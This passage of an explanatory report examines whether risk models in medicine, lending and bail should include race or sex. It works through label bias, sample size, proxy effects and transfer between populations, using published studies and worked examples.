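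### When an input matters differently, and there are enough data

When an input has a different effect in one group, developers have to estimate a separate weight for it from that group's records alone. If there are too few records, the separate weight can be less accurate than a single weight shared by all groups.

Suppose a one-unit rise in some input adds 6 percentage points of risk in a small group and 4 points in everyone else. A shared model might estimate 4.2 points, which is 1.8 too low for the small group. A separate estimate for that group would be right on average, but with 500 patients its standard error might be 3 points, so it would typically miss by more than 1.8. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so with 2,000 patients the standard error would be 1.5 points, and the separate estimate would be the better choice.

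This probably explains why Khor and colleagues gained nothing further from interactions or separate models. When they let race interact with every input, AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.68 for both Hispanic and Asian patients, but only from 0.76 to 0.75 for white patients. The calibration slope for Asian patients was 0.58, so their predictions were too extreme, a typical sign of *overfitting*, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data. Separate models brought the groups' false-negative rates within about 1 percentage point of each other, but raised the overall rate from 7.2% to 8.5%.

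The researchers attribute this to the small samples. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* (Siddique, Evans and colleagues, 2023) cites a rule of thumb that a model needs 10 to 20 outcomes per variable. A model using the patient characteristics that Khor and colleagues list would need about 17 weights, and so at least 170 recurrences in each group. Only about 61 Asian and 76 Black patients had a recurrence within three years. Zink and colleagues, by contrast, had about 800 cancers among Black participants and 300 among white participants, and they added only one interaction, which they had a specific reason to expect.

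Neighborhood deprivation is another input whose weight may differ by race. *Risk prediction of advanced colorectal neoplasia varies by race* examined whether a neighborhood deprivation index helps predict advanced growths in the bowel. Among white patients, a model without the index overestimated risk in affluent neighborhoods and underestimated it in poor ones, and adding the index corrected this. Among Black patients, the growths did not become significantly more common as deprivation rose, and adding the index did little to improve calibration. A developer who replaced race with the index and gave it the same weight for everyone could therefore improve predictions mainly for white patients.

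### Could developers measure the causes instead?

Race often predicts illness because it stands in for causes such as poverty, pollution or body shape. Many researchers argue that developers should measure those causes directly. *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) recommends always asking whether data on social conditions could supplement or replace race.

Experts do not fully agree on how strict to be about using race as a proxy. Siddique and colleagues surveyed nine experts while developing a checklist for racial bias in clinical models. One proposed question was whether a model had avoided using race as a proxy for something that developers could measure more accurately. The experts gave this question an average score of 7.5 out of 10, and their scores had the widest spread of any question. The final checklist instead asks whether developers gave a transparent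 reason for using race.

The best-studied test of the idea is lung function, which doctors judge by comparing the air a patient can breathe out with a prediction for a healthy person. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (Shah, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used data on about 160,000 healthy adults from UK Biobank and the US survey NHANES. At the same age and sex, Black adults breathed out 0.87 liters less than white adults in the British data and 0.69 less in the American data.

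The researchers trained models on the British data, adding inputs one at a time. At each step they measured how much adding race would still reduce the average error for Black adults. If the new inputs captured everything race was a proxy for, this reduction would fall to zero.

| Inputs | Reduction in error from adding race, UK Biobank | Reduction in error from adding race, NHANES |
|---|---|---|
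| Age, sex and standing height | 47.4% | 29.5% |
| Also sitting height | 42.6% | 20.5% |
| Also waist size | 40.3% | 0.9% |
| Also immigration status | 24.8% | 10.7% |

Once a model included sitting height and waist size, adding race barely improved predictions in the American data but still reduced the error by 40% in the British data. This difference may be partly because a weight on race learned in Britain fits Americans poorly. For Asian adults in NHANES, adding race made predictions worse. Adding the body measurements to a model without race cut the error for Black Americans by 24%.

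Income, education and exposure to smoke or dust explained almost none of the racial gap that remained after the models included height and sitting height. Shah and colleagues suggest that a person's current circumstances may be a poor measure of lifetime exposure, especially in childhood. Adding immigration status reduced the error in the British data, perhaps because it helps predict race there, but in the American data it raised the average error for Hispanic adults from 0.38 to 0.55 liters.

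Better predictions of healthy lung function do not necessarily mean better diagnoses, because some people in the "healthy" sample may have had undetected disease.

Neighborhood measures have had mixed results elsewhere. Scott, Terry and Gu (2026), in *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study*, replaced race with an index of area deprivation and three survey scores, including one for how much residents trust their neighbors. The share of cancers among the 20% of women with the highest predicted risk changed by less than 4 percentage points. Scott and colleagues conclude that neighborhood measures may be able to replace race.

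Their data offer only weak support for this. All their models were poor at identifying who had cancer, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.62, and about two-thirds of the survey scores were missing, so the researchers estimated them. More importantly, they chose up to three women without cancer for each woman with it, so their sample cannot be used to check whether predicted risks match actual rates. The large breast cancer study found that removing race made this match worse.

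For heart disease, the PREVENT calculator's optional deprivation index has a modest effect. *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup* compares PREVENT's risk scores with those from the older equations, which used race. Scores fell most for Black patients, and including the index only partly closed the gap. This does not show that the new scores are too low. According to *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, the older equations substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group, while PREVENT's calibration slopes were close to 1.

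Detailed information about individuals can sometimes fully explain a difference between groups. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes an analysis of 48,170 people in NHANES in which premature death was 60% more common among Black people than among white people. Income, education, food security and other social factors accounted for the entire difference. But health records seldom contain reliable data on these factors, so developers often have to use neighborhood averages, which can be years out of date and do not distinguish a poor household from a rich one on the same street.

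## When does removing the attribute help, or make no difference?

An aware model fits its training records more closely than a blind one, but the records can be wrong. *Label bias* is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups, for example because police arrest members of one group more often for the same behavior. An aware model learns this error along with any real difference in risk. Leaving out the attribute removes some of both, which can bring predictions closer to the truth.

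### How much label bias does it take?

Suppose the records overstate the outcome for one group by the same amount D at every value of the other inputs, and are correct for everyone else. The direct effect measured in the records, b2, then equals the real difference plus D.

If the recorded gap between the groups' average outcomes is G, the true gap is G − D. The aware model reproduces G, so its gap is too wide by D. The blind model's gap is narrower than G by b2·(1 − R²), the part of the direct effect that the other inputs don't recover. It therefore differs from the true gap by D − b2·(1 − R²), which is smaller in size than D when

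0 < b2·(1 − R²) < 2D

The blind model's gap is exactly right when b2·(1 − R²) equals D. When b2·(1 − R²) is greater than 2D, removing the attribute discards so much real difference that the blind model does worse than the model that includes the attribute. The two models predict the same gap if b2 is 0 or R² is 1.

For the 100 defendants, b2 is 33 percentage points and b2·(1 − R²) is about 25. Suppose courts record missed dates more readily for Black defendants, perhaps because clerks excuse white defendants who arrive late. If this difference in recording accounts for more than about 12 of the 33 points, removing race brings the predicted gap closer to the truth.

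| Artifact in the records (D) | True gap | Aware model's gap (60 points) | Blind model's gap (35 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 55 points | 5 too wide | 20 too narrow |
| 15 points | 45 points | 15 too wide | 10 too narrow |
| 25 points | 35 points | 25 too wide | About right |
| 33 points | 27 points | 33 too wide | 8 too wide |

The blind model can predict the gap between the groups correctly and still be wrong about each group. If D is 25 points, 55% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants actually miss court, but the blind model predicts 68% and 32%, which is over 12 points too high for both groups. The aware model would be 25 points too high for Black defendants and exactly right for white defendants, so removing race shifts half of the error onto white defendants.

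Label bias has to be larger for the blind model to compare individuals more accurately than the aware model. If two defendants have the same record but differ in race, the aware model puts their risks 33 points apart and the blind model gives them the same risk. The real difference is 33 − D, where D is the number of points added by label bias, so the blind model is closer only if D is more than 16.5. If D is 15, removing race would make the average gap between groups more accurate but comparisons between such defendants slightly less accurate.

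Developers seldom know D, and much of the dispute about race in medicine is about how large it is. *What is the general Welfare?* quotes an objection to the economists who want to keep race in risk scores. According to this objection, the best decisions do use every input associated with the outcome, but the economists' argument assumes that racial data in medicine are sufficiently free from bias.

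### Arrests, health costs and missed diagnoses

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel proved a more general result in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023). Leaving out an input generally improves predictions of the true outcome if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it raises the recorded outcome but lowers the true one, or the reverse. For the defendants, D would have to be more than 33 points to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so leaving the input out can also help when D is smaller.

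Their main example is neighborhood. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives where police patrol heavily. That person probably committed fewer offenses, and so may be less likely to offend again, but is more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests would then rate the wrong person as riskier. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county, but had to simulate who reoffended because nobody observes all crime. Leaving out neighborhood helped when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and hurt when they assumed these people were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

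Health records allow a better test because they include a measure of need. Some US health systems offer extra care to the patients with the highest predicted medical costs. Costs understate the needs of Black patients, who tend to receive less care than equally sick white patients. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared a model that predicted costs from 150 inputs with one that used 128, leaving out demographics and past costs. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race, because much of the improvement may have come from removing past costs.

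Removing the attribute does little if label bias hides a real difference in risk. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) simulates a disease that is about 28% more common in one group when the other inputs are equal. Doctors test members of that group half as often in the early stage of the disease. With equal testing, the group would have 34% more diagnoses than the model with the attribute predicts, and 30% more than the model without it predicts. The extra illness and the missed diagnoses probably almost cancel out in the records, which would leave almost no direct effect to remove.

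Correcting the outcomes reduced the shortfall to 1%. The method uses the stage of disease at diagnosis to estimate how many diagnoses are missing from the records, since late diagnoses suggest that doctors are missing early cases.

The researchers also predicted kidney disease in 123,460 people from UK Biobank. Removing ethnicity, sex and deprivation left the shortfall among people without diabetes at 55%. This makes sense because diabetes affected testing far more than any of those attributes, multiplying the odds of a urine test by ten. Correcting the outcomes cut the shortfall to 1% here too. This is weaker evidence than the simulation, because the researchers used the same correction method to construct the outcomes they tested against.

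### Predicting emergency admissions

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, studied an outcome that is itself a decision and may be biased. They used 376,211 emergency visits to a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019 to train neural networks to predict whether a visit would end in admission. The inputs were the patient's main complaint, age, sex, vital signs, means of arrival and triage score, which rates urgency.

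Adding race left overall accuracy at 76.8% and raised AUC only from 0.838 to 0.839. But it changed whom the model flagged for admission:

| Group | Visits ending in admission | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race | Specificity without race | Specificity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.829 | 0.821 |
| Black | 29% | 0.535 | 0.432 | 0.886 | 0.929 |
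| Hispanic | 25% | 0.489 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.943 |
| Asian | 31% | 0.580 | 0.545 | 0.899 | 0.911 |

In the test data, the aware model missed about 735 more of the 7,113 admissions of Black patients than the blind model, but raised about 774 fewer false alarms. Accuracy therefore rose slightly for Black patients, and also rose for Hispanic patients. Adding race would be a small improvement if past admissions perfectly reflected need. But if the hospital admitted too few Black and Hispanic patients, the aware model would reproduce that error more closely than the blind one.

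Adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients, which widened the gap between them by 5 points. Under the 2D condition, the blind model's gap is therefore closer to the truth if the hospital under-admitted Black patients by more than 2.5 points relative to White patients with the same need. For Hispanic patients, whose average prediction fell by 5.0 points, the threshold is about 3.5 points.

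There is some evidence that Black patients were under-admitted. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* covers the same Boston hospital and a second site. White patients were more likely to be admitted than Black patients of the same age and sex with the same complaint and triage score. They were also more likely to receive a blood count, a metabolic panel and a blood culture. These gaps could still reflect differences in illness that the matching did not capture.

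Death rates provide a partial check. *Trends of Racial/Ethnic Differences in Emergency Department Care Outcomes Among Adults* (Zhang, Carabello and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 247,989 US emergency visits between 2005 and 2016. After adjustment for factors such as age, insurance and symptoms, Black patients had 10% lower odds of admission than white patients but were 1.26 times as likely to die in the emergency department or hospital. At the Boston hospital's overall admission rate of 37%, 10% lower odds would lower the rate by about 2.4 percentage points, close to the 2.5 needed. The higher death rate suggests that Black patients may have had greater needs than white patients, which would make the shortfall larger, but it could also reflect poorer treatment.

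The case is weaker for Hispanic patients. Zhang and colleagues found no difference in the odds of admission between Hispanic and white patients, although one Boston hospital may not follow the national pattern.

The triage score may be biased as well. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* covers 297,355 adult visits. The adjusted odds of being sent to the high-acuity area were 24% lower for Black patients and 13% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. The difference appeared for complaints that depend on the patient's account, such as chest pain, but not for those that staff could observe or measure. A model that includes race can normally correct for an input that understates one group's need, but not if the recorded outcome understates it too.

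Licoppe and colleagues add that some patients insist on admission and others refuse it, and the records don't show whether the doctor or the patient made the decision. They recommend leaving race out of clinical models unless developers have first evaluated its effect. That is sensible, but their results can't show which of the two models better identifies patients who need a bed. To find out, researchers would need an outcome that depends less on the hospital's decision, such as death or a return visit soon after discharge.

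### When there are too few records

Even with perfect records, developers have to estimate the attribute's direct effect, b2, and a poor estimate can make predictions worse than leaving the attribute out. Leaving it out assumes that the effect is zero, which gives a squared error of b2². Estimating the effect gives an average squared error equal to the square of the standard error. So leaving the attribute out gives better predictions on average when its true effect is smaller than the standard error of the estimate.

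This rule is a special case of a broader result. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) shows that a model that omits a real predictor can forecast better than the true model. This is most likely when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted predictor has a weak effect, or the inputs are highly correlated.

For a group that makes up a share p of n records, the standard error in a linear model is

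σ / √(n·p·(1 − p)·(1 − R²))

where σ is the typical size of the aware model's errors. Suppose 10% of people have the outcome (so σ is about 0.3), 5% belong to the group and R² is 0.1. With 2,000 records, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a real difference of 2 points is better left out. With 20,000 records it is 1.0 point, and the same difference is worth including. A higher R² makes the estimate less precise, because fewer people have inputs that are unusual for their group.

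The rule is hard to apply in practice because developers don't know the true effect and can only compare models on new data. It also concerns only average accuracy, and an attribute that improves the average can still make predictions less accurate for particular groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, found this when they added age group and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. The overall error rate fell from 20.4% to 19.4%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. These groups had 123 and 49 people, so the increases amount to about three extra mistakes for the women and one for the men.

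The model had one term for sex and one for each age group, so it treated the risk of women over 60 as the sum of the effects of being a woman and being over 60. If the real risk is different, the prediction can be worse than one that uses neither attribute. Small samples are not the main explanation, because these are error rates on the training data, where a lack of records doesn't prevent a model from fitting well. A term for each combination of sex and age group would fix the problem, but it would have to be estimated from fewer people. Suriyakumar and colleagues show that the group size needed to guarantee that a gain carries over to new patients grows roughly with the inverse square of the gain, so a gain half as large requires about four times as many people.

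They also tested a model that predicts death among 2,066 intensive-care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race together changed the error rate on new patients as follows:

| Group | Change in error rate, women | Change in error rate, men |
|---|---|---|
| Black | −3.5 points | +2.7 points |
| White | −2.0 points | −8.1 points |
| Other | −6.6 points | +1.9 points |

Black men and men in the "other" category would have been better off with a model that used neither sex nor race. A separate model for Black men had an error rate 15.6 points lower than that model's. Using the attribute more fully can therefore sometimes correct a badly specified group term. The researchers recommend comparing the models group by group and including race only where there is evidence of a gain.

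### When the model moves to a new population

A direct effect learned in one place can be wrong in another. As with individual comparisons, using the learned effect helps if the real effect in the new population is more than about half the learned effect, and hurts if it is smaller than that.

The lung-function models that Shah and colleagues trained in Britain and tested in the United States fit this rule well. In the British data, Asian adults breathed out 1.01 liters less than white adults of the same age and sex, and height explained 39% of the difference, leaving about 0.62 liters. In the American data, the difference was 0.87 liters and height explained 60%, leaving about 0.35 liters. The remaining American difference was slightly more than half the British one, so an adjustment based on British data should have little effect on accuracy there. Adding race to the model with height cut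 the average error for Asian adults by 48% in Britain but raised it by 1.8% in the United States.

Sitting height explained more of the difference in the United States than in Britain, so the British adjustment fitted even less well once the models included sitting height. Adding race then raised the American error by 9.3%. For Black adults, the difference left after accounting for height was similar in the two countries, at about 0.72 liters in Britain and 0.65 in the United States. This is consistent with the large improvement that adding race brought for Black Americans in the same model.

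The estimates for Asian Americans are rough because only about 100 of the 3,367 people in the American data (3%) were in that group. "Asian" probably also describes a different mix of people in Britain and the United States. The British data had no Hispanic category, so the researchers had to put Hispanic Americans under "other". Using race then raised the average error for Hispanic Americans by 22% in the model that included height.

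A model that leaves out race may still transfer poorly to a new place, since its weights partly reflect the racial make-up of the original population. But a model that includes race also depends on racial categories meaning the same thing in both places.

### What happened when medicine removed race?

Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026) report in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. By May 2026, medical societies had removed it from equations for childbirth, kidney function, heart disease and lung function. Two other societies kept race in calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because they judged that the accuracy lost by removing it would be unfair to underserved patients.

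The childbirth calculator estimates the chance that a woman who has had a cesarean can give birth vaginally. The older version gave Black and Hispanic women lower estimates. The newer one drops race and ethnicity and uses treatment for chronic high blood pressure instead. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* links the old version to unequal counseling and describes race-neutral equations in obstetrics as promising for fairness without a loss of accuracy. If the old difference in success rates was real, the new calculator may overstate some women's chances, leading more of them to go through labor and then need surgery. But doctors decide when to stop an attempt and operate, so the recorded success rates may partly reflect unequal treatment.

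The old kidney equation raised the estimates for Black patients by about 16%. It relied on creatinine, a waste product in the blood that tends to be higher when the kidneys work less well. Black Americans had higher average levels, which researchers attributed to greater muscle mass. The developers of the new creatinine equation refitted it with age and sex, without a substitute for race. If the old adjustment reflected a real difference, the new estimates will be too low on average for Black patients and too high for others. Supporters of the change argue that the muscle explanation was weak and that the old adjustment delayed diagnoses and transplants. Underestimates can also cause harm, such as unnecessarily low doses of some drugs. A second blood marker, cystatin C, depends less on muscle mass and can improve the estimate without using race.

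The PREVENT equations for heart disease leave out race and offer an optional deprivation index instead. They are better calibrated than the older equations, but this doesn't show that removing race improved accuracy, because the developers also changed the data and other inputs. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a 2018 revision of the older equations that used more diverse data and predicted risk significantly better, especially for Black Americans. Better data probably explain much of PREVENT's improvement as well.

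Patients may not find the deprivation index more acceptable than race. Adibi and Sadatsafavi surveyed 994 adults in 43 countries and found that 75% were comfortable with race or ethnicity in a clinical calculator, but only 47% were comfortable with a postal or ZIP code.

### The lung-function equation

Unlike the others, lung-function equations predict a healthy result, which doctors compare with the patient's own. The 2012 equations had separate predictions for four racial groups and an average of them for everyone else. The 2022 version, GLI-Global, weights the four groups equally and makes one prediction for people of the same age, sex and height, with no new variable to replace race.

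Removing race from the prediction of normal lung function makes patients' final scores correlate with race. When doctors compared Black patients with other Black people, the scores did not correlate with race. Compared with a common standard, Black patients score lower on average, so doctors are more likely to diagnose them with lung disease. Whether these diagnoses are more accurate depends on why the groups differ. The old equations classified damaged lungs as normal if pollution, poverty and other harmful exposures explain the gap, but the new one classifies some healthy lungs as diseased if body proportions explain it.

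Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculated that GLI-Global's predictions for Black adults had moved 62% of the way from the old Black values to the old white values, which amounts to assuming that harmful exposures caused 62% of the gap. A team that included both researchers had earlier estimated this share at 26%. For Asian adults, the figures were 39% and 7%. The earlier estimates may miss some lifetime exposure, but they would have to be far too low for the new equation's assumption to be right.

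Supporters of GLI-Global cite weak evidence when they point out that its scores predict symptoms, hospital visits and death about as well as the old ones did. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show why by testing a deliberately absurd equation in which everyone is expected to breathe out the same amount, whatever their age, sex or height. Its scores predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.64 for GLI-Global and 0.60 for the race-specific equations. Older people breathe out less and die sooner, so not adjusting for age makes the score a better predictor of death but a worse test of lung disease. Not adjusting for race could improve predictions in the same misleading way.

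The change also affects decisions outside the clinic. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites estimates that twice as many Black adults would qualify for payments for impaired lungs, while a quarter fewer white adults would. But more Black applicants would fail the lung test for jobs such as firefighting. US workplace rules had required a racial adjustment in 1978 to prevent this kind of exclusion. In a study that gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, the new equation also cut referrals of Black patients for lung cancer surgery from 79% to 53%.

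Shah and colleagues added sitting height and waist size to their race-free model, and better measurements like these could ease the conflict. But waist size changes over time, so it may be a poor guide to how much air a healthy person should breathe out.

Doctors and the public disagree about the change. In a survey of 66 US lung specialists, 64% recommended the race-averaged equation and 9% the race-specific ones. In the 43-country survey, 28% preferred the race-averaged equation and 40% the race-specific ones. Many respondents also said the racial categories in existing calculators did not describe them.

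## What have studies of blind models in lending and bail found?

In lending and bail, a blind model that underestimates a group's risk tends to favor that group, because people with low risk scores get cheaper loans or release before trial. Outcome data are also incomplete in both fields, because nobody knows whether a rejected applicant would have repaid or whether a jailed defendant would have come to court.

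### An audit of an online lender

For *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (December 2025), Coots, Bartlett, Nyarko and Goel had unusually full access to a US lending platform's data. The platform's software approves and prices every loan without human involvement, and its risk model does not use race or sex. The researchers studied 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019, for which they had monthly repayments and every input to the risk model. They also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including rejected ones.

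US law prohibits lenders from collecting race or sex on applications for loans other than mortgages, so the platform estimated sex from first names and race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses surnames and addresses. The researchers used the probabilities from BISG as weights, so a borrower with a 70% chance of being Black and a 30% chance of being white counted as 0.7 of a Black borrower and 0.3 of a white one.

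Simple comparisons between groups would have revealed little. A lender may approve fewer applicants from one group because they are worse credit risks on average. Comparing people with the same inputs doesn't help either, because a blind model gives them the same price by design, even if that price is wrong for one of them.

Default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender predicts everyone's risk of default perfectly and lends to anyone with a risk below 10%. If most approved borrowers in one group have a risk of 2% and most in another have a risk of 9%, the two groups' default rates will differ widely, even though the lender applied the same standard to both.

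The researchers instead compared the lender's returns, a test first proposed by the economist Gary Becker. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers just enough more to cover the extra losses, so loans to every group should earn about the same. A lender that wants to earn 8% on one-year loans and expects 10% of borrowers to repay nothing has to charge 20%, since 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. If 12% of a group default, the lender earns only 5.6% on that group and has charged it too little for its risk. If 8% default, the lender earns 10.4% and has charged the group too much.

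The audit measured the *internal rate of return*, which is the annual rate at which the repayments, discounted for time, equal the amount lent.

| Group | Annual return to the lender | Average interest rate | Borrowers who defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| Hispanic | 8.3% to 8.8% | 20.3% | 12.4% |
| White | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.4% | 10.7% |
| Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
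| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Black borrowers defaulted more often than Hispanic borrowers but paid slightly lower rates. Women paid almost the same rates as men, although they defaulted less often. Relative to risk, the lender's prices therefore favored Black borrowers over other racial groups and men over women. These findings come from returns on real loans priced by a model in use, whereas Fuster and colleagues simulated a mortgage market.

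### Other explanations for the gap

A lender that dislikes risk may want a higher return from riskier borrowers, so unequal returns don't always mean the loans were mispriced. This lender did set higher target returns for riskier loans. Its average targets were among the highest for Black borrowers and for men, the groups whose loans lost the largest shares of the money lent. The lender's dislike of risk should therefore have made their loans slightly more profitable than others, but they were less profitable.

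Another possibility is that some groups shop around more and accept only good offers. To test this, the researchers estimated what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had accepted the loan they first requested. Loans to Black borrowers and to men still earned less. The estimate involves some guesswork because it includes predicted returns on loans that nobody took out. For race, the acceptance rates also provide little support for the shopping explanation. Choosier applicants would probably accept fewer offers, but Black applicants accepted 16.4% of theirs, compared with 13.4% for white applicants.

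### Rebuilding the blind model

The remaining explanation is that the lender's model misjudged risk. The lender withheld its risk scores, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same inputs, using a method that combines many decision trees. They tested its predictions on loans it had not been trained on. They then trained an aware model that also used the estimated probabilities of each race and sex.

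The blind model's predictions were close to actual default rates for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but clearly too low for Black borrowers. They were about right for men and slightly too high for women. The aware model was well calibrated for every group.

The errors by race fit the earlier pattern for a small group with higher risk at equal inputs, since Black borrowers made up only about 10% of the sample. The researchers suggest that borrowers with similar incomes and credit histories may differ in whether they have friends or family who can help in a crisis, but they can't test this with their data.

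The errors by sex match the expected pattern less closely, because two groups of similar size should have errors of similar size in opposite directions. The error for men may have been too small to see clearly. The platform also could not infer sex for 17% of borrowers, who defaulted more often than either men or women and may account for some of the underestimated risk.

A rebuilt model may differ from the original, so the researchers also checked the lender's actual interest rates for signs of the same errors. Among borrowers charged the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted slightly less often than men. Since the lender charges higher rates to borrowers it estimates to be riskier, its model probably made similar errors. This check needs only interest rates, defaults and estimates of each borrower's group, so regulators could repeat it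 without access to a lender's model.

### What adding race and sex would change

Adding race and sex barely improved the model's ability to separate borrowers who defaulted from those who repaid. Its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, which is well within the margin of error. But using the aware model would have changed who got a loan and at what price:

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
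|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | About +1 point | Almost none |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Almost none |

These figures come from simulations, because no lender has used the aware model. They also depend on risk estimates for applicants who never received a loan and so could not repay or default.

In this market, leaving out race helped Black borrowers as a group, while leaving out sex hurt women. A blind model therefore doesn't always harm minorities. But an approval doesn't always benefit the borrower, since someone who defaults may struggle to get credit later. The audit measured the lender's profits, so it doesn't show how many borrowers were better off.

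The profit test also cannot detect every kind of discrimination. If a lender rejected Black applicants at random and charged the rest fair prices, its returns would be equal across groups. The results therefore concern pricing more than approval. Errors in estimated race may also hide part of the gap, because they put some people in the wrong group. The researchers cite work suggesting that such estimates can substantially understate racial disparities.

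The loans came from a single company, but several other studies found similar results. The researchers cite studies in which consumer credit scores also underestimated risk for Black borrowers, and business credit scores underestimated it for minority business owners. Another study found that among subprime borrowers, who have weak credit histories, credit scores overestimated risk for women.

### Proxy effects in New York bail decisions

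Yang and Dobbie judged blind models in bail less favorably. Their 100 defendants were invented, but they also tested prediction formulas on real court records from New York City. Every commonly used pretrial risk tool they surveyed leaves out race, and many also leave out education and employment, but nearly all include inputs correlated with race. In the New York data, such inputs had substantial proxy effects, raising the predicted risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants.

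They then compared which defendants would be detained under different formulas. Both of their corrections, which remove the proxy effects, substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained compared with the usual blind formulas. This too is a simulation, so it shows how the formulas would have sorted past defendants but not what judges would have done with the scores.

An invented example with 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants shows how a modest proxy effect can change who goes to jail. A prior record adds 10 percentage points of risk, a serious charge adds 12, and being Black adds 20. In the example, 200 Black defendants and 100 white defendants have only a record, 100 defendants in each group have only a serious charge, and nobody has both.

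If developers leave out race and retrain the model, the weight on a record rises from 10 to 14 points, because two-thirds of the people with a record are Black. The weight on a serious charge rises only from 12 to just under 13. A record now counts for more than a serious charge. If the jail has 200 places and they go to the defendants with the highest scores, the choice of formula matters a great deal:

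| Formula | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained |
|---|---|---|
| Aware | 200 | 0 |
| Blind | About 133 | About 67 |
| Race-neutral weights (10 and 12 points) | 100 | 100 |

With the race-neutral weights, all 200 detention places go to people with a serious charge. With the blind weights, they go to 200 of the 300 people with a record, most of whom are Black. So the blind formula detains more Black defendants than the race-neutral benchmark but fewer than the aware formula. Yang and Dobbie judge blind tools against the race-neutral benchmark, whereas the lending audit judged them against actual risk, which helps explain why they reached opposite conclusions.

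### Defendants with the same potential for misconduct

The economists David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull used a different measure in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (2021). They compared Black and white defendants in New York City who had the same potential for misconduct before trial, meaning that either both would commit misconduct if released or neither would. A machine-learning algorithm they trained without race or ethnicity recommended releasing white defendants 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same potential. This difference accounted for 77% of the total racial gap in its recommendations. A simpler formula, modeled on a widely used risk tool, had a similar gap.

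Nobody can observe whether a defendant who stays in jail would have committed misconduct if released. Released defendants are not a fair sample, because judges try to release the safest people. To address this, the economists used the fact that New York City assigns cases to bail judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants, and differences in their results come from how many people they release.

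Suppose, for one racial group, that judges release different shares of defendants with these results:

| Share of defendants the judge releases | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 22% |
| 80% | 24% |
| 90% | 26% |

Misconduct rises as judges release riskier people. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives an estimate that 28% of the whole group would commit misconduct if released.

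The economists extended a second trend in the same way to estimate the share of the whole group that the algorithm would release *and* that would commit misconduct. Say this is 14%. The algorithm's recommendation is known for everyone, including people in jail, so the share it would release can be counted directly. Suppose that share is 70%. The algorithm would then release 14/28 = 50% of the 28% who would commit misconduct, and (70 − 14)/(100 − 28) = 78% of those who would not. Repeating the calculation for the other group shows how differently the algorithm treats people in the two groups who have the same potential for misconduct.

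The method is a clever way to handle missing outcomes, but it assumes the trend continues beyond the most lenient judges. If the people even those judges detain are unusually dangerous, the estimates will be too low. It also relies on recorded misconduct, so label bias can affect the comparison.

### Does the 8-point gap come from leaving out race?

Omitting race may not have caused the gap that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull measured. Even a perfectly calibrated score can produce such a gap when one group has more high-risk inputs, as in the earlier clinic example.

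Yang and Dobbie's example of 100 defendants shows that adding race can make such a gap much larger. Suppose a court detains anyone with a predicted risk above 60%. The blind model predicts a risk of 82% for everyone with a record, so the court detains them all. The aware model predicts 91% for Black defendants with a record and 58% for white defendants with a record, so the court releases those white defendants.

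| Share released | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Black, would miss court | 9% | 9% |
| White, would miss court | 13% | 100% |
| Black, would appear | 63% | 63% |
| White, would appear | 84% | 100% |

Half the defendants in this example would miss court. Averaged over those who would and those who would not, the blind model releases white defendants about 13 percentage points more often than Black defendants who would behave the same way. With the aware model, the gap is about 64 points. These numbers are extreme because the example has only one ordinary input and a very large direct effect. Even so, researchers would need to make the same comparison for an aware algorithm before the New York finding could settle whether to include race.

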